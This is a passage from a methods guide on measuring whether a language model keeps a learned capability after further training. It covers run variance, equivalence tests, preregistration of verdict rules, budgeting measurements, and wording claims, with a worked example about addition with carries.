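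*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two models when a tester has only one run of each. The scores must differ by more than 2.77 times the standard deviation between runs for the difference to exceed ordinary variation. If the standard deviation is 8 points, the scores must differ by more than about 22 points. The tester still has to estimate the standard deviation, and the paper warns that its own estimates, from six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts single runs for some narrow measurements, such as speed, but not for a claim that a method is stable across runs.

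A claim that later training did no harm is harder to support than it looks, because a small test can easily fail to find a real loss. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing in advance a margin $\delta$ that is too small to matter, and claiming equivalence only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within it. If the models are really equal, an 80% chance of success requires about

$$n \ge \frac{2(\sigma^2 + v)(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

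runs of each. With a total standard deviation of 4 points and a margin of 5, this gives 11, and a correction for small samples raises it to 12. In their own comparison of two image-model training methods, which had the same ratio of variation to margin, two runs of each had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. They also show how poorly a few runs estimate the variation. The 95% interval for the number of runs needed went from 4 to 3,542.

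### What to decide before seeing the results

In the worked example, a tester could call the rule intact after 300 updates based on the conflict score, or lost based on the original swap. With in-domain accuracy as the main metric and a threshold of 95%, the model would pass even after 3,000 updates. A tester who chooses the metric after seeing the results can therefore reach almost any verdict. Making more comparisons also raises the risk of at least one false alarm, from 5% for a single comparison to 40% for ten independent ones.

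*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) simulates how far such choices can change a conclusion. The experiment tested whether language models are biased towards a number mentioned earlier, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The bias was strong, absent or reversed depending on the combination. Vaccaro argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap to rerun, because researchers can try many versions and report only one.

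For a persistence test, the registered plan should state:

- the later training, the checkpoints, the number of runs and the reasons for excluding one
- the main metric, the loss event and its threshold
- the control models and the rule for combining the results into a verdict
- what would make a result impossible to interpret
- any pilot experiments and what the tester changed because of them

Li and Sreedhar wrote their verdict rule as a program before looking at the data. A verdict counted only if the model still solved the agree items, and they marked predictions as unscoreable when a measurement failed its checks. The plan should also cover the possibility that its main assumption is wrong. Wilam expected the sets of neurons to settle and registered nine predictions. The sets didn't settle, so seven of the predictions couldn't be evaluated.

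Registration allows unplanned analyses, but the tester has to label them as exploratory. Registration also depends on honesty, because, as a researcher interviewed for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) pointed out, someone could register a plan and then depart from it without others noticing. Publishing the dated plan with the code and the individual results makes this harder. So does reporting failed predictions, as Li and Sreedhar did for 12 of their 42.

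### When there is money for two or three measurements

Almost every tester should start with conflict and agree items. They need no access to the model's internals, and together they reveal the most common way in-domain accuracy can be misleading. Which measurement to use next depends on the decision the tester has to make.

A company that wants to release the model should spend the rest on more training runs and on labelling a sample of real requests to find out how many are conflict items. It can skip the probe and the swaps, because its customers will see only the answers.

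A developer who wants a dangerous capability gone should try varied prompts and then retrain the model alongside a never-taught control.

A researcher who relies on an earlier account of the mechanism needs the swap, with a new search if the old component stops working.

A probe takes little compute but rarely belongs among the first three measurements. Yang and Park used one to predict which pretrained models would generalise well after fine-tuning. The top tenth of the models by probe score contained 7 of the 15 best. That is much better than chance, but it missed more than half of them.

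### Wording the claim

Suppose the developer in the worked example repeats everything from the teaching onwards, for a total of three runs. Final conflict accuracy is 5%, 12% and 84%, and agree accuracy stays at 99% in each run. If the capability counts as lost when conflict accuracy is below 70%, it survived in one of the three runs. The 95% interval for the survival rate is 1% to 91%, so the developer should report each run and not just the average of 34%.

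The data would support this claim:

> After 3,000 updates of instruction tuning on this dataset, without replay, two of three models correctly answered at most 12% of 200 sums with a carry, while all three still correctly answered 99% of matched sums without a carry. In the one model that was retrained, accuracy on sums with a carry returned to 80% after 40 updates, while a control that had never learned to carry needed 400 updates to reach 80%. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the loss occurs.

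They would not support this one:

> The model keeps 97% of its ability to add after instruction tuning.

The 97% figure is the ratio of the first model's in-domain scores (95.2% to 98.6%), but that model now gets 19 out of 20 sums with a carry wrong.
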